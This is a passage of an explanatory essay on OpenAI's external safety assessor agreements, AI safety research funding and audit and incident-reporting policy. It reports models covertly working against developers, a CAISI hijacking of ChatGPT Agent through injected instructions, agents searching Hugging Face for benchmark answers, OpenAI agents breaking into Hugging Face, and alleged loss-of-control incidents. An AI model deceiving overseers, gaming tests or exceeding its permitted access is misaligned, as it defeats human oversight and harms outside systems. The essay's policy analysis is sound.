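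Altman had promised to match this offer. On November 16 OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, whose tasks and terms differ.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI approves which staff they interview |
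| METR | Alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed in October |
| Transluce | Gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests | Only models, documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's researchers, but will publish findings |

Many AI safety researchers said the assessors' access fell well short of an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that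 OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

The rules on publication have improved. In an earlier pilot at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research gave the company a 61-page report but could publish only a broad summary, and they could not disclose what OpenAI had removed, according to Channel NewsAsia's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Apollo can now explain how any redactions affect its conclusions, and OpenAI cannot remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, seems right to welcome the agreements and the choice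 of partners while insisting that they do not fulfil Altman's promise.

Both schemes are also weaker than the comparison with bank examiners suggests. An examiner works for a regulator that can fine a bank, demand its records and restrict its business. METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation and cannot stop a training run. The inquiry into the July attack had the same weakness. OpenAI did not let the investigators use the model mainly responsible, and it had failed to preserve about 10% of the agents' logs. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation in this way.

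### Where research money goes

The dispute has also changed what researchers study. Government institutes and AI companies now test agents' autonomy, as METR did in 2023. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety and misalignment tests on each other's public models, which OpenAI called the first exercise of its kind. That summer the American government's testing centre, CAISI, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent. CAISI's experts combined the flaws with instructions that hijacked the agent, and the resulting attack worked about half the time, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). The team had at first believed the product's security measures made the flaws useless to an attacker.

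Public funding for this work varies greatly. Britain gave the group that became its AI Security Institute £100 million in 2023. Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute the following year. Sanger calls the American institute a bit player in the current debates.

The Singapore Consensus is the closest researchers have come to a shared agenda. Its first edition, in 2025, divided the work into assessing risks, building systems that people can trust, and controlling systems after release by monitoring them and intervening. It also encouraged rivals to cooperate where sharing results benefits them all, much as competing airlines share information about accidents. This work doesn't require agreement about superintelligence, because a better way to detect hidden flaws is useful both to people who fear extinction and to people who only want a reliable assistant.

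People who expect severe misalignment have funded more specific work, such as the non-agentic AI that Bengio's LawZero is developing. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety, offered $40 million for technical research in early 2025, and that summer the UK AI Security Institute launched a £15 million fund for alignment research.

Sceptics favour research on making agents reliable and on defending the systems they might attack. Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues built the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which by late 2025 had recorded more than 21,000 agent runs at a cost of about $40,000. In the records, the team found agents searching Hugging Face for the test's answers instead of solving the problem. Months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The team's finding shows that reliability research can uncover early signs of the behaviour that worries the other side. The US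 government has also funded work on defence through a Pentagon research agency's competition, which offered $29.5 million in prizes for AI that finds and repairs flaws in widely used software.

All these sums are tiny compared with the hundreds of billions of dollars that technology companies are spending on data centres. Open Philanthropy's $40 million is 0.04% of $100 billion. Companies may already spend much more on safety than outside funders do. If a company monitored $1 billion worth of computing at OpenAI's estimated rate, the monitoring would cost $200 million, five times what Open Philanthropy offered. Most knowledge about controlling agents may therefore come from the companies that sell them, which makes outside access to their results more valuable.

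### Measures with support on both sides

Outside audits have the widest support of any measure in the dispute. Amodei and Altman want them, and Sacks praised them in the accord. Dorsey and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, support independent evaluation but resist an imposed slowdown. In their joint statement, Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team call for auditors and whistleblower protections. MIRI would consider such measures far too weak, but a treaty that limited training would also need inspectors.

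The agreement does not extend to what should happen when an auditor finds a problem. A supporter of pacing would want the company to slow down. Narayanan and Kapoor would want it to publish the problem so that hospitals and software companies could protect themselves, and Sanders would want a federal department to refuse permission. The accord and both evaluator schemes leave the question open.

Incident reporting also has broad support. OpenAI has called for national rules requiring both reporting and independent assessments. The main difficulty is defining an incident. SB 53 mostly covers events that kill or injure someone, but also some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. Lawyers could disagree about whether the July attack qualified. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than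 we thought* points out that OpenAI did not have to publish as much detail as it did.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the attack was one of 80 incidents at OpenAI that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The state has sued the company, but no court has tested the claim yet. If the number is even roughly right, the public has heard about only a small share of the incidents a reporting law would need to cover, and most of them may have happened during training and testing, before there was a product to regulate.

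Dorsey's worry about regulatory capture is easier to address. SB 53's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the Kill Switch Act would use a similar limit. A startup with $5 million in the bank would be exempt under both. This suits both Dorsey and those who are most worried about the largest models, at least while small companies can't afford to build such models.
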